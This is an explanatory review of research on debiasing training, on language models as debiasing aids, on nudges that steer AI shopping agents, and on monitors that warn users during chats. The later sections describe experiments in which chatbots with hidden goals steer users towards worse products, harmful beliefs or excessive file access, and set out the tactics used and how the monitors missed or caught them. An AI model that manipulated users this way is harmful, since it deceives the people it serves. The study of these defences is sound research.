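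In the case, the head of a motor-racing team must decide whether to race on a cold day despite a history of engine failures. The story and the possible winnings favour racing. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed and seems to show no pattern. Another, drawn to a different scale, shows the races without failures. Only someone who compares the two can see that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. The case is a disguised version of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*.

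Of the 108 students who solved the case before any training, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had already played the game. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, with a margin of error from about 2 to 25. For every seven or eight students trained, one fewer chose to race, which was the worse decision, though most of the trained students still chose it. The accepted manuscript describes the trained students as 29% less likely to race, but the two rates imply 19%, which is the figure in the abstract of the journal version, *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*.

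The training seems to have worked by making students less one-sided. Those who had played the game wrote fewer arguments for racing than those who hadn't (an average of 1.45, compared with 2.07), but not significantly more against it. They were also less confident in their decisions. The effect showed no clear sign of fading. Of the students trained within the previous 11 days, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those trained six or seven weeks earlier, and this difference could be due to chance.

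The main weakness is that students picked their own training dates, so the more careful ones may have signed up early. The trained group scored slightly higher on a short test of resisting intuitive but wrong answers, which could reflect an existing difference between the groups or an effect of the game. The training effect remained after Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades. They also compared only the 50 students who played within a day of the case, before or after, who should have been more alike. The gap was larger in this group, at 50% compared with 86%, but the estimate is very imprecise with so few students.

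### Replications and failures

The racing study is almost the only evidence of transfer. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, searched for studies that tested debiasing at least two weeks later or in a realistic new setting. They found twelve, and only the racing study met their standard for transfer. They suspect that its students had learned only to look for evidence against a hypothesis, and had not become less prone to confirmation bias in general. That habit can still be worth teaching if people remember to use it.

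Most of the twelve studies found that games can reduce some biases for weeks, but several results did not hold up. Korteling and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Shaw and colleagues repeated earlier work with a different game. The new game also reduced confirmation bias but, unlike the original, had no effect on the bias blind spot. Rhodes and colleagues tested five games in 2017, and four still outperformed a video after eight weeks. In their second experiment, none of the three best games did so after twelve weeks. Lee and colleagues found in 2016 that a game worked no better than a slideshow, though using both worked better than either alone. Aczel and colleagues tested training without games or videos in 2015 and found no significant effect on any individual bias four weeks later.

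A larger review, *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases* (Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues, 2025), suggests that ordinary teaching has a small effect. It combined 41 randomised trials with students and found an average improvement of 0.26 standard deviations, which means the average trained student does better than about 60% of untrained ones. All the studies had design weaknesses or left out details needed to rule them out, and there was some risk of publication bias. The review also found representativeness hard to reduce, although that bias fell the most in Morewedge and colleagues' experiments.

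The students who had played the game before the racing case scored 0.53 and 0.63 standard deviations better than the others on two bias questionnaires. These differences are about twice the average in the review, but they come from a single course that the same researchers had helped to develop.

### What personal feedback adds

People often attribute the games' advantage over the videos to personal feedback, but the games also lasted twice as long and included practice and extra lessons in logic and statistics. Yoon and colleagues came closest to separating these causes. Some of their participants could not play, but watched another person's game live on their own screens, including the feedback on that person's decisions.

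After training, people who played the game were 0.92 standard deviations less biased than people who had seen the video, and those who watched someone else play were 0.49 less biased. Watchers therefore got about half of the game's advantage without receiving feedback on their own answers. The difference between players and watchers could be due to chance. It didn't matter whether the watchers had seen a more or a less biased player.

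The exception was projection, where players did clearly better than watchers. This makes sense, because a person has to compare her own opinions with other people's to find out how much she overestimates their agreement with her, and she can't learn that from someone else's answers.

Varying the feedback within a game also had little effect. Bessarabova and colleagues, whose work Korteling and colleagues review, tested this in two experiments with about 1,300 people in all. The blind spot shrank by about the same amount with or without explicit feedback about biases, and with immediate or delayed feedback. *Implicit and Explicit Training in the Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, by Dunbar, Miller and colleagues, found that a game worked better than a video when it explained the biases explicitly and people played it repeatedly. Repetition and clear explanation may therefore matter more than the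 personal score.

General instruction can reduce bias without personal feedback. In an experiment by Heerma van Voss and colleagues, risk analysts and students heard a 15-minute lecture and then discussed the same racing case as a group. Both groups showed less confirmation bias afterwards, on questions about national risks and on unrelated ones. The experiment had no untrained group, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The analysts also still gave biased answers to at least 35% of the questions.

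These results suggest that personal feedback adds a little to a good lesson, and more when the bias concerns how people see themselves. This fits the earlier finding that a personality questionnaire helped people recognise ads aimed at their own type. People who get a personal record without a lesson, as in the committee experiment, have to work out for themselves whether the imbalance is a mistake and what to do about it. A better test would give everyone the same lessons and practice, and vary only whether the examples came from the learner's own decisions or a stranger's.

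The answer affects privacy as well as teaching. If a course that uses a stranger's mistakes works nearly as well as one that uses the learner's own, a protective tool has little reason to keep a profile of the learner's biases. Biases like projection are an exception, but even then the tool could delete the learner's answers after the lesson.

It remains unclear how well such training would protect people from someone trying to exploit them. The racing case pushed readers towards the wrong decision, but it did not change in response to their choices, whereas the adversary in Dezfouli and colleagues' games could adapt. The six biases were also chosen for their importance to intelligence analysts, so a traveller who has spent an hour learning to question her hypotheses may still hurry when she sees a countdown clock.

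## Language models as debiasing helpers

A chatbot can question the traveller while she is deciding whether to book a room, whereas a course on bias ends before she sees a countdown clock. She can also ask the chatbot to check its own advice, or have an AI agent book the room so that she never sees the clock. Experiments on these three uses have had mixed results.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

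People may use AI advice better if they commit to their own answer first. *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026) tested this with 130 people in the UK, using two puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents. The other was the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant decides whether to switch doors after the host opens a losing one.

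One group solved the puzzles alone and got 33% right. A second group could immediately click on three ready-made questions to ChatGPT and got 49% right. A third group first saw each puzzle without help and could answer or skip it. They then saw it again with ChatGPT available, and their score rose from 38% to 67%. Their final score was 18 percentage points higher than the second group's, with a margin of error from 2 to 34 points.

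The third group probably did better because it asked for more help. The 41 people with immediate access clicked on 26 questions between them, so at least 15 never consulted ChatGPT. The 39 people who first saw the puzzles without ChatGPT clicked on 52. ChatGPT's replies were scripted and always correct, so asking more was bound to help. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people became better at judging advice.

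The extra questions could do harm if the adviser is bad. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments also answered every question before talking to the AI, yet it persuaded nearly half of one group to abandon a correct answer they had been confident about.

### Asking people how they might be wrong

Psychologists have tested whether asking people to reconsider improves their judgements, without involving any AI. *Could you be wrong* (Hills, 2025) describes an experiment by Herzog and Hertwig in which people answered factual questions, considered how their first answers might be wrong, and then answered again. Combining the two answers improved accuracy about ten times as much as it did when people simply answered a second time.

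A likely reason is that errors in opposite directions cancel out. If two estimates are off by *e₁* and *e₂*, their average is off by:

(*e₁* + *e₂*) / 2

Suppose the traveller guesses that a room normally costs €140, when the true figure is €115. When asked why she might be wrong, she remembers that it is low season and guesses €100. Her first guess is €25 too high and her second is €15 too low, so their average is only €5 too high. If she had guessed again without being asked why she might be wrong, she might have said €135, and the average would have been €22.50 too high.

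A chatbot could ask this question without knowing which bias is at work. To test whether the question helps, researchers would need to have the chatbot ask it of only some users, chosen at random. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) adapts six established choice problems for chatbot conversations, and these would suit such a trial. Three concern framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes are described in different words, and three concern status quo bias, the preference for leaving things as they are.

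### Asking the model whether it could be wrong

In July 2025, Hills also gave ChatGPT-4o several tasks and followed each answer with the question "could you be wrong?" In one task, ChatGPT had to assign words to Sara or John. It gave "home" and "children" to Sara and "salary" and "career" to John. After the follow-up question, it attributed these choices to traditional gender stereotypes.

In another task, ChatGPT answered a multiple-choice question about an invented disease, although "I don't know" was an option. Its second reply noted that the disease appeared to be fictional. Hills also asked about the "too much choice effect", the idea that people with more options are less likely to choose or less happy with their choice. The first reply left out the evidence against the effect, including a review of 50 experiments that found an average effect close to zero. The second reply mentioned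 the controversy. Hills ran each example more than ten times with similar results, and other models behaved in much the same way.

These are demonstrations rather than a scored test, and all three first answers had something wrong with them. A model that replies "yes, I could be wrong" to everything gives the user no help in telling good answers from bad ones. It may also abandon good ones. If a model is right in a share *a* of cases, and the question makes it fix a share *c* of its wrong answers and spoil a share *d* of its right ones, then:

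accuracy afterwards = *a* + *c*(1 − *a*) − *da*

For a model that is right 80% of the time, the question raises accuracy only if the share of wrong answers it fixes is more than four times the share of right answers it spoils. If it fixes 40% of the wrong answers but spoils 15% of the right ones, accuracy falls from 80% to 76%.

The user can avoid this trade-off by treating the second reply as extra information instead of a new verdict. For example, a traveller who asks whether a hotel deal is good may learn from the second reply that the chatbot didn't know the dates of a local festival, which she can then check herself.

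Asking a model to reconsider is also unlikely to remove a bias completely. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested several ways to reduce anchoring in language models. None eliminated it, though having the model reason before answering helped most.

### An instruction that helps with one bias and hurts with another

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how a general debiasing instruction affects 30 biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. For each bias, it used pairs of business scenarios that differed only in a trigger, such as a mention that another company's similar product had just succeeded. For each scenario, the model estimated a value, such as the chance of success, by picking one of eleven options from 0% to 100%.

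An answer counted as accurate if it matched the model's answer to the same scenario without the trigger. The instruction was to think carefully, evaluate all options fairly and "base your decision only on the objective facts and expected outcomes". The table shows results for five of the 30 biases, averaged over the three models.

| Bias | Accuracy without instruction | Accuracy with instruction | Change in points |
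|---|---|---|---|
| Illusion of control (overestimating one's influence on events) | 16.5% | 24.2% | +7.7 |
| Framing | 17.7% | 24.3% | +6.6 |
| Mental accounting (treating money differently depending on its source or purpose) | 33.4% | 16.8% | −16.6 |
| Disposition effect (selling winning investments too early and keeping losing ones) | 82.4% | 62.8% | −19.6 |
| Hyperbolic discounting (giving too much weight to immediate rewards) | 42.8% | 21.8% | −21.0 |

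Across all 30 biases, accuracy fell by 4.4 points. Even where the instruction helped with framing, about three quarters of the answers still did not match.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the instruction may interfere with rules of thumb that work well for financial decisions. The drop in accuracy may also come from the scoring. The answers used for comparison apparently came from prompts without the instruction, so if the instruction made a model more cautious in general, any answer that changed as a result would count as an error. The drop shows that the instruction changed some answers, but it doesn't show that the original answers were right.

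The instruction seemed to work much better on a simpler problem. In opinion surveys, the models picked the first option about 78% of the time, compared with 37% by chance. Telling them that the options were in random order raised their score for ignoring position by 40.5 points. But in the example prompts, the version with this note also shuffled the options, which may have produced some of the gain.

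### How a correction damages a sound judgement

A correction can make a judgement worse simply by being too large. Suppose a crossed-out price raises the traveller's estimate of a room's value by *b* euros, and a warning makes her lower it by *c* euros. Her error changes from *b* to |*b* − *c*|, so the warning helps only if:

*b* > *c*/2

If the room is worth €100 and the crossed-out price has raised her estimate to €110, a warning that makes her subtract €30 leaves her estimate at €80, which is €20 too low instead of €10 too high. The same warning would lower the estimate of someone the price had not influenced from a correct €100 to €70.

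A tool could match the size of its correction to each person's bias if that bias were known, but individual biases are hard to measure accurately. Asking a buyer "What would you pay if you had not seen the old price?" is safer than telling her "you probably overestimate prices", because the question doesn't specify the direction or size of the correction. She may still overcorrect if she takes the question as a hint that her estimate is too high.

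### When more detailed advice backfires

Longer instructions can be worse than short ones. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve language models questions that psychologists had written to reveal human biases. In the first question of one pair, a person receives $1,000 and chooses between a sure gain of $500 and a coin toss for another $1,000 or nothing. Most people take the sure gain. In the second question, the person receives $2,000 and chooses between a sure loss of $500 and a coin toss for losing $1,000 or nothing. Most people now prefer the coin toss, although the final amounts are the same in both questions.

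The standard of rationality for such choices was *expected utility*, a theory in which people value each possible outcome by its effect on their total wealth and weight it by its probability. Telling the models in one sentence to think like a rational investor who uses this theory increased rational answers by 4.3% on questions about preferences and by 3.3% on questions about beliefs, though chance could more easily explain the second increase.

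Bini and colleagues then added more detail on three of the questions. A four-step procedure for calculating expected utility did not reduce bias. A summary of prospect theory, with an instruction to avoid the human mistakes it described, cut rational answers by about 29% and increased human-like ones by about 20%.

They suggest that too much information hinders the models. Another possibility is that models imitate whatever the prompt describes. The summary had several paragraphs on how people err and only one sentence on avoiding those errors. Telling the models to think like an ordinary retail investor also made their answers about preferences 3.9% less rational, which fits this explanation.

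If models imitate the people described to them, a protective assistant could reproduce the biases in a user's profile. A note that "this user is strongly averse to losses" might lead it to give loss-averse advice. Nobody tested this in the finance study. The models in that study and in *CogBias* date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently, so anyone building such an assistant would have to test such notes on the model they plan to use.

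### Biases in AI-assisted work

People who work with a language model all day have many chances to accept its mistakes. For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven student and seven professional programmers work on their own projects and think aloud for an hour each. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as editing code or writing a prompt, and judged whether each one showed a bias.

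One study found a bias in 434 of the 808 actions that involved a language model (53.7%). Its other figures imply a rate of 42.7% for actions that did not. In one case, a programmer pasted in code from ChatGPT that failed to run. She kept duplicating it and blamed the software environment before she noticed that the file path was wrong.

This difference doesn't show that language models cause bias. The programmers chose when to use one, and may have done so mainly when they were stuck or in a hurry. People take more shortcuts in those situations with or without a model. The statistical test also treated all 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people.

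Earlier work makes a large overall increase in biased actions less likely. In a similar study of programmers without language models, 45.7% of actions showed a bias, compared with 47.1% of all actions here. The biases may have moved from one part of the work to another. But the two studies observed different people, so this comparison is also weak.

It is also unclear how many of the biased actions were mistakes. Zhou and colleagues recorded which actions the programmers later undid or discarded. Using a newer list of biases that covers work with AI, they found that programmers reversed 29.8% of the biased actions involving a model, and 29.5% of all actions involving one. Knowing that an action was biased therefore barely helped predict whether it would be reversed. The newer list also counts thanking a chatbot as a bias, because doing so treats software as human. A tool that warned programmers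 about every action the list counts as biased would interrupt them constantly, often for no good reason.

The study helps show where a warning might be useful. Programmers reversed 43% of the actions they took with a model while clinging to an early assumption, the highest rate for any common bias. In a follow-up survey, some programmers suggested that a model should ask for clarification when a user keeps returning with the same problem.

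### Letting an agent do the shopping

A booking site can still influence an AI agent that books the room for the traveller, even though the agent won't feel rushed by a clock. Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested whether ordinary nudges influence such agents. They sent 3,600 agents, built on six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, to a simulated online grocery shop, where each agent bought one of two products in each of six categories.

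In one version of the shop, one product in each pair was already selected. In another, one product was labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category. A third version had neither nudge. The researchers nudged half the agents towards one product in each pair and half towards the other, so agents that ignored the nudges would have chosen the nudged product 50% of the time.

*Nudging Decision Models* (Kaltenpoth, Bösch and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with three *decision models*, which are fast, cheap systems that pick from a list of options without writing any text. The table shows how often each kind of agent chose the nudged product.

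| Agent | Preselected product | Product with satisfaction label |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, reasoning off | 92% | 96% |
| Language model, high reasoning | 86% | 98% |
| Decision models | 97.5% to 99.9% | 75% to 96% |

These percentages understate the influence, because half of the nudges pointed to a product the agent would have chosen anyway. If a nudge never puts an agent off, the share of the other choices that it changes is:

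2 × (share choosing the nudged product) − 1

By this formula, preselecting a product changed 84% of the choices it could change with reasoning off and 72% with high reasoning. Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly to both nudges than people did in the original experiment.

On average, more reasoning weakened the effect of the default but slightly strengthened that of the satisfaction label, with large differences between models. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product only 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default no longer had any visible effect on it. GPT-5.4-mini followed the satisfaction label 99% of the time with high reasoning, up from 91% without it. A likely explanation is that a label, unlike a default, gives an agent a reason to use in its reasoning.

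Following these nudges did not necessarily harm the user. The user in the experiments was planning a meal for friends and told the language-model agents to choose whichever products they preferred, without mentioning price, taste or diet. An agent with no reason to change a preselected product may sensibly leave it alone, and a customer-satisfaction label is useful information if it is true. The experiments therefore show that agents are easy to steer when the user has given them no criteria. A harder test would be to tell the agent to buy the cheapest product and then preselect a more expensive one.

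Agents could also make a manipulator's work easier. Dezfouli and colleagues had to collect choices from hundreds of people to train their adversary. A shop that wants to steer agents can skip this step, because it can practise on the same agent that its customers use. One run with a decision model cost about $0.0012 on average, so testing page designs over 10,000 runs would cost about $12. The shop could then use a design that worked on every customer with that agent.

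Halimeh and colleagues propose that an agent check each important purchase against the user's stated criteria before it pays. For the traveller, these could be a maximum price, free cancellation and no extras she did not ask for. The check would catch a pre-ticked insurance policy even if the agent had missed it on the page. If a room met all her criteria, the check would not catch a false claim that it was the last one left, because the agent would still need to find out whether there was any reason to hurry.

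## Monitors that warn users during a manipulative chat

A traveller who asks a chatbot to recommend a hotel cannot see whether a hotel chain pays the company behind it. Unlike a countdown clock, which always makes the same appeal, a chatbot can answer each of her objections and try something else when one approach fails. In 2026, three research teams tested monitors that read such conversations as they happen and warn the user. In all three experiments, warnings made people less likely to be steered by the chatbot. Only one team also measured how the warnings affected people whose chatbot was honest.

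### Chatbots with hidden goals

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people discussed imaginary decisions with GPT-4o. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had four options, and the researchers designed one to be the best. Of the three worse products, one might not exist, one exceeded the budget, and one had a low price but a subscription that made it cost more in the end. People rated the options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

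A neutral version of the chatbot had instructions to help the user. A manipulative version had instructions to steer the user towards one of the worse options. Its prompt promised 100 points if the user chose that option, 50 for any other worse option and none for the best one. A third version had the same goal plus a list of established manipulation tactics.

People who talked to the neutral chatbot switched to a worse product in 28.3% of cases, compared with 61.4% and 59.6% for the two manipulative versions. (The paper's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral chatbot, but the reported effect size fits the lower figure.) For emotional problems, the rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. Giving one of the manipulative versions a list of tactics made no clear difference to these rates, so a company could steer its users by giving a chatbot a goal, without any expertise in persuasion.

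The tactics the chatbot picked from its list would also be hard to spot. When the chatbot discussed products, 30% of its replies tried to put the user in a good mood and 23% diverted the user's attention. Only 3% created urgency and 2% used guilt. A monitor that looked only for obvious pressure would miss most of this manipulation.

In the study by Sabour and colleagues, most people voiced no suspicion of the manipulative chatbots. Among those who discussed products with the two manipulative versions, 13% and 29% mentioned signs of ulterior motives. For emotional problems, the figures were 8% and 10%. The researchers did not ask about ulterior motives, so more people may have noticed signs without mentioning them. Between 76% and 87% still found the manipulative chatbots helpful.

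Telling people that they are dealing with an AI does not solve this problem. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reports on an experiment in which biased AI recommendations could deter people from the best investment even when they would have chosen it on their own. Fabian Herweg, one of the researchers, argues that the objectives built into the system and the economic interests behind it are what matter. A useful monitor therefore has to give the user some idea of the chatbot's objectives.

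### Earlier detectors

Most earlier tools looked for dark patterns on web pages and in apps, and their makers rarely tested whether users then chose differently. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) reviews several of these tools. UIGuard finds dark patterns in screenshots of mobile apps, and its evaluation measured what people learned. Researchers testing browser extensions asked users whether the warnings seemed useful. Dark Pita also lets users alter the dark patterns on a page, but its two-week trial with 15 people did not assess whether this changed their behaviour.

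The few results from conversations were discouraging. In a shopping experiment that Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite, fewer than a quarter of participants noticed that a chatbot was promoting sponsored products, and "Sponsored" labels did not significantly reduce its influence. In another experiment, people who recognised that an assistant was steering them still often chose the product it promoted.

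### AI Watchdog: an alert after each suspicious reply

AI Watchdog is a cartoon dog that sits beside the chat window and barks when it detects a dark pattern. After every reply from the chatbot, a separate language model, Llama 3.3 70B, checks the latest exchange against definitions of five patterns:

- flattery
- favouring one brand
- claiming human feelings or memories
- slipping in a topic the user never raised
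- encouraging something harmful

If it finds one, the dog names the suspected pattern and asks a question about the reply, but leaves the decision to the user.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested the dog with 150 Americans, who used a chatbot based on GPT-4o to plan a week in Paris and then research a work presentation. The researchers instructed the chatbot to use a dark pattern in 10 of its 28 replies, each followed by a choice. For example, it described one hotel as "a boutique gem" but gave a cheaper, better-rated hotel nearby a single plain sentence. Compliance meant choosing the favoured option or, in most cases, accepting the chatbot's suggestion.

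The monitor had no information about which replies would contain a dark pattern, but its definitions closely matched the chatbot's instructions. The chatbot had to describe the favoured hotel in two or three sentences and the other in exactly one. The monitor's definition of brand bias included giving several sentences to one option and a single sentence to the other. A company that wanted to favour a hotel could do so in some other way.

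Thirty people took part in each of five groups:

| Help from AI Watchdog | Compliance | Dark patterns flagged by users |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing and a writing exercise beforehand | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| Immediate warning that users could dismiss | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| Immediate warning that required a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the warning that users could dismiss reduced compliance significantly, by 18 percentage points (margin of error about 8 to 28), or roughly two of the ten choices. The result was clearest for the hotels, where half of the people without help chose the more expensive, lower-rated one, compared with 13% of those who got the dismissible warning.

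Participants could click a flag beside any message they found manipulative, but 80% of them never flagged a dark pattern. This is weak evidence that they failed to notice any, because someone who has just seen a warning about a message may see little reason to flag it herself. Ratings collected at the end are more informative. People who had seen the warnings rated dark patterns as no more present in the conversation than the others did, so the warnings seem to have changed their choices without making the conversation seem more manipulative to them.

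The compliance figures also don't show how often people made mistakes, since some of the suggestions that followed compliments may have been good. The study reports no acceptance rates for the choices people made after ordinary replies, so it is unclear whether the warnings made people turn down more suggestions of every kind.

False alarms make this more likely. In the group with dismissible warnings, the monitor caught about 8.7 of the 10 planned dark patterns and raised about 4 alerts on other replies. The average user thus saw about 13 alerts in 28 replies, and nearly a third were on replies with no planned manipulation. Two human coders checked a sample of such replies, and each found a dark pattern in only 2%, so most of the extra alerts were probably wrong.

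### Why a written reply did not help

Poonsiriwong and colleagues had expected the required reply to protect users best. It is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think or respond before they can continue. Earlier experiments had found that it can make people less likely to accept wrong AI advice on single decisions.

In this experiment, people who had to reply to the warning complied 9 percentage points more often than those who could dismiss it. The margin of error ranges from about 1 point less to 20 points more, so requiring a reply may have increased compliance or made no difference, but it is unlikely to have reduced it much. Adding a writing exercise to the briefing before the conversation also had no noticeable effect.

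Writing a reply after a dozen alerts may have used up attention people needed for the choice. Some may also have talked themselves into the chatbot's suggestion while explaining their thinking. The researchers suggest both possibilities but didn't measure either. They also accepted any text as a reply, so people in a hurry could have typed a single word to dismiss the alert.

Other ways of making people think might still work. In the puzzle experiment described earlier, people did better when they attempted an answer before they could use ChatGPT. A traveller who writes down her budget and preferred area before the chat can compare the chatbot's suggestions with them. By the time she replies to a warning, she has already read the sales pitch.

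### DISARM: showing the manipulator's own plan

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed warning. After the chatbot's third reply, a notice introduced the interface and warned users that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under each manipulative reply labelled the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlighted the relevant phrase and showed the tactic's name, how it might influence the user and what hidden aim it might serve. A summary styled like a nutrition label showed a count of the tactics used so far.

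The design came from interviews with 12 people who tried a prototype. They rarely used a panel that listed every tactic in detail, and most did not want repeated interruptions. The final version therefore interrupts users once and then lets them decide how much to read.

In the main experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot about a topic on which they had no strong opinion, such as managing their money. The chatbot secretly pushed everyone towards a harmful belief, such as one favouring high-risk financial decisions. Participants rated how true the belief was from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. On average, they moved 15.3 points towards the belief without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, a 78% reduction.

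DISARM had a great advantage over any real monitor because it didn't have to detect manipulation. Before each reply, the chatbot wrote a plan that could include one of 17 tactics and one of five hidden aims, and the interface showed this information to the user. A company that manipulates its customers would be very unlikely to publish such a plan.

Smith and colleagues had also tried to identify tactics and aims from the conversation alone. Two of them independently labelled 100 replies, and a language model labelled the same ones. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was between 0.35 and 0.49 for the two researchers, but only between 0.01 and 0.11 for the model and the researchers. The 78% reduction therefore shows how much warnings could achieve if the monitor already knew the tactics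 and aims. A monitor that had to infer them from the conversation would probably achieve less.

Everyone in the experiment faced a manipulative chatbot. The results do not show whether users of DISARM would still accept good advice from an honest chatbot, or how they would react if the tags were often wrong.

The warnings affected people's opinion of the chatbot more than their willingness to act on its advice. Trust in its good intentions fell from 5.0 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations, while willingness to act fell by 0.52. Warned users challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5% of their messages and offered no resistance in about 40%. Those who resisted less tended to change their beliefs more, but this may be because people who were harder to persuade argued more.

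Each participant had to send at least seven messages, so nobody could respond to the warning by leaving early. Leaving may be the safest response to a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim. Smith and colleagues warn that an interface that helps people argue with a manipulator could make continuing the chat seem safe, and they suggest offering a clear way to leave.

### LLM Wardens: private advice from a second model

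The monitor in *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) is a second language model, called the warden, that has no access to the chatbot's plans. After each chatbot message, the warden reads the whole conversation and either sends the user a private note or does nothing. The user can ignore the note, and the warden cannot block or change the chatbot's messages.

The warden's instructions describe general warning signs, such as false urgency, guilt and growing pressure after the user objects. They also tell it not to comment on routine requests or mere speculation. They do not reveal the assistant's goal or whether it is honest. Each note contains a short warning and one concrete piece of advice.

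Wachowiak and colleagues tested the warden with 120 people, who each made four decisions. Some had a warden throughout. Everyone had a manipulative assistant for two decisions and an honest one for the other two. The researchers counted a manipulative assistant as successful if the user's final decision matched its hidden goal, and an honest one as successful if the user made the right decision for the task.

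| Decision | What the manipulative assistant wanted | Drop in its success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | The weaker of two candidates | 19 (could be due to chance) |
| File access | Access to the user's whole home folder for a simple website project | 39 |
| Business pitch | A bold plan that would probably pay off less | 38 |
| Investment | A fund with high fees for the broker | 45 |

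Overall, manipulative assistants succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. Some users would presumably have made the worse choice without any manipulation, so neither figure measures the assistant's influence alone.

The warden may have succeeded where DISARM's classifier did poorly because their tasks differed. The classifier had to identify the exact tactic and hidden aim, whereas a warden can help by pointing out that a website project does not need access to every personal file. Some of the warden's notes were close to advice on the decision itself. In the investment task, it told one user, "Stick to your calculations on Expected Value." The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of exposing manipulation from the benefit of good advice.

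### When the assistant is honest

Adding a warden also reduced honest assistants' success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, with the largest drops in the hiring and investment tasks. In one false alarm, the warden flagged an honest assistant for raising new doubts about the user's preferred candidate. An assistant should raise such doubts if the user is about to hire the weaker candidate, but a manipulative assistant would also raise them if the user preferred the stronger one. The warden can tell these cases apart only by judging the candidates itself.

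In the investment task, the warden cast suspicion on honest advice to choose the fund with the best average return. This reinforced some users' wish to avoid the worst outcome. For the business pitch, however, users with an honest assistant made better choices when they had a warden.

Counting lost successes can also exaggerate the harm. In the file task, honest assistants needed access to a folder for good reasons, and the warden made users less willing to grant it. But most of these users offered to upload particular files or paste in the text instead, which completed the task while exposing less of the folder.

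Designers might avoid some false alarms by dropping medium-risk warnings. Wachowiak and colleagues also ran thousands of conversations in which language models played the users. In these conversations, the warden sent more than twice as many high-risk warnings about manipulative assistants as about honest ones. But it sent fewer medium-risk warnings about manipulative assistants than about honest ones, so a medium-risk warning was a slight sign that the assistant was honest. Nobody has tested how much protection real users would lose without these warnings.

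### How common manipulation must be for monitoring to pay

Half of the conversations in the *LLM Wardens* experiment were manipulative. If the share is much lower in everyday use, the losses from false alarms could outweigh the protection.

Suppose the traveller's phone monitors 1,000 conversations, 100 of them manipulative. At the rates found in the experiment, the warden would prevent 35 wrong choices in those 100 conversations but cause about 77 people to miss a good choice in the other 900. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, people would be better off without the warden.

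To find the break-even point, let *m* be the share of conversations that are manipulative, *W* the cost of a wrongly steered choice and *G* the cost of a lost good choice. Monitoring pays when:

0.35 × *m* × *W* > 0.086 × (1 − *m*) × *G*

Solving this for *m* gives:

*m* > 0.086*G* / (0.35*W* + 0.086*G*)

When the costs are equal, this comes to 0.086/0.436, or about 20%. Unequal costs can move the threshold a long way:

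| Cost of a wrongly steered choice, compared with a lost good choice | Share of manipulative conversations above which monitoring pays |
|---|---|
| One fifth as much | 55% |
| Half as much | 33% |
| The same | 20% |
| 5 times as much | 5% |
| 20 times as much | 1% |

A monitor therefore makes more sense when wrongly agreeing to a request would do much more harm than wrongly refusing it. If a chatbot asks for access to all of someone's files, wrongly agreeing could expose years of private documents, while wrongly refusing might mean a few minutes of uploading. Monitoring would be worthwhile even if only one such request in a hundred were manipulative. A traveller choosing between two similar hotels loses about as much by missing the good one as by booking the bad one, so monitoring would be worthwhile only if she expected manipulation in at least a fifth of her conversations.

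The 20% threshold is also imprecise because the experiment had roughly 120 honest conversations with a warden and 120 without. If honest assistants succeeded about 80% of the time without a warden, the margin of error on the 8.6-point loss is about plus or minus 11 points. The threshold could then be anywhere from zero to about 35%, if both kinds of error are equally harmful. In the simulated conversations, the warden prevented fewer wrong choices (22.3 points) and reduced honest assistants' success more (14.8 points), which puts the threshold at 40%.

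The calculation also assumes that people respond to warnings the same way no matter how often the warnings are false. In practice, people pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. If only one conversation in 50 were manipulative, most warnings would be false alarms, and users might soon dismiss them all unread. The warnings would then do less harm to honest advice, but they would also stop protecting users from manipulation.

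### Why these warnings did more than ad popups

These results look much better than those for the popups on targeted ads, which removed only about a quarter of a small advantage. Part of the reason may be that the chatbots had much more influence than the ads to begin with, so the warnings had more to undo.

Timing is a less likely explanation. The popup was as immediate as any of the chat warnings. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people briefed before the conversation complied only about 6 points more often than those who got dismissible warnings during it, a difference that could be due to chance.

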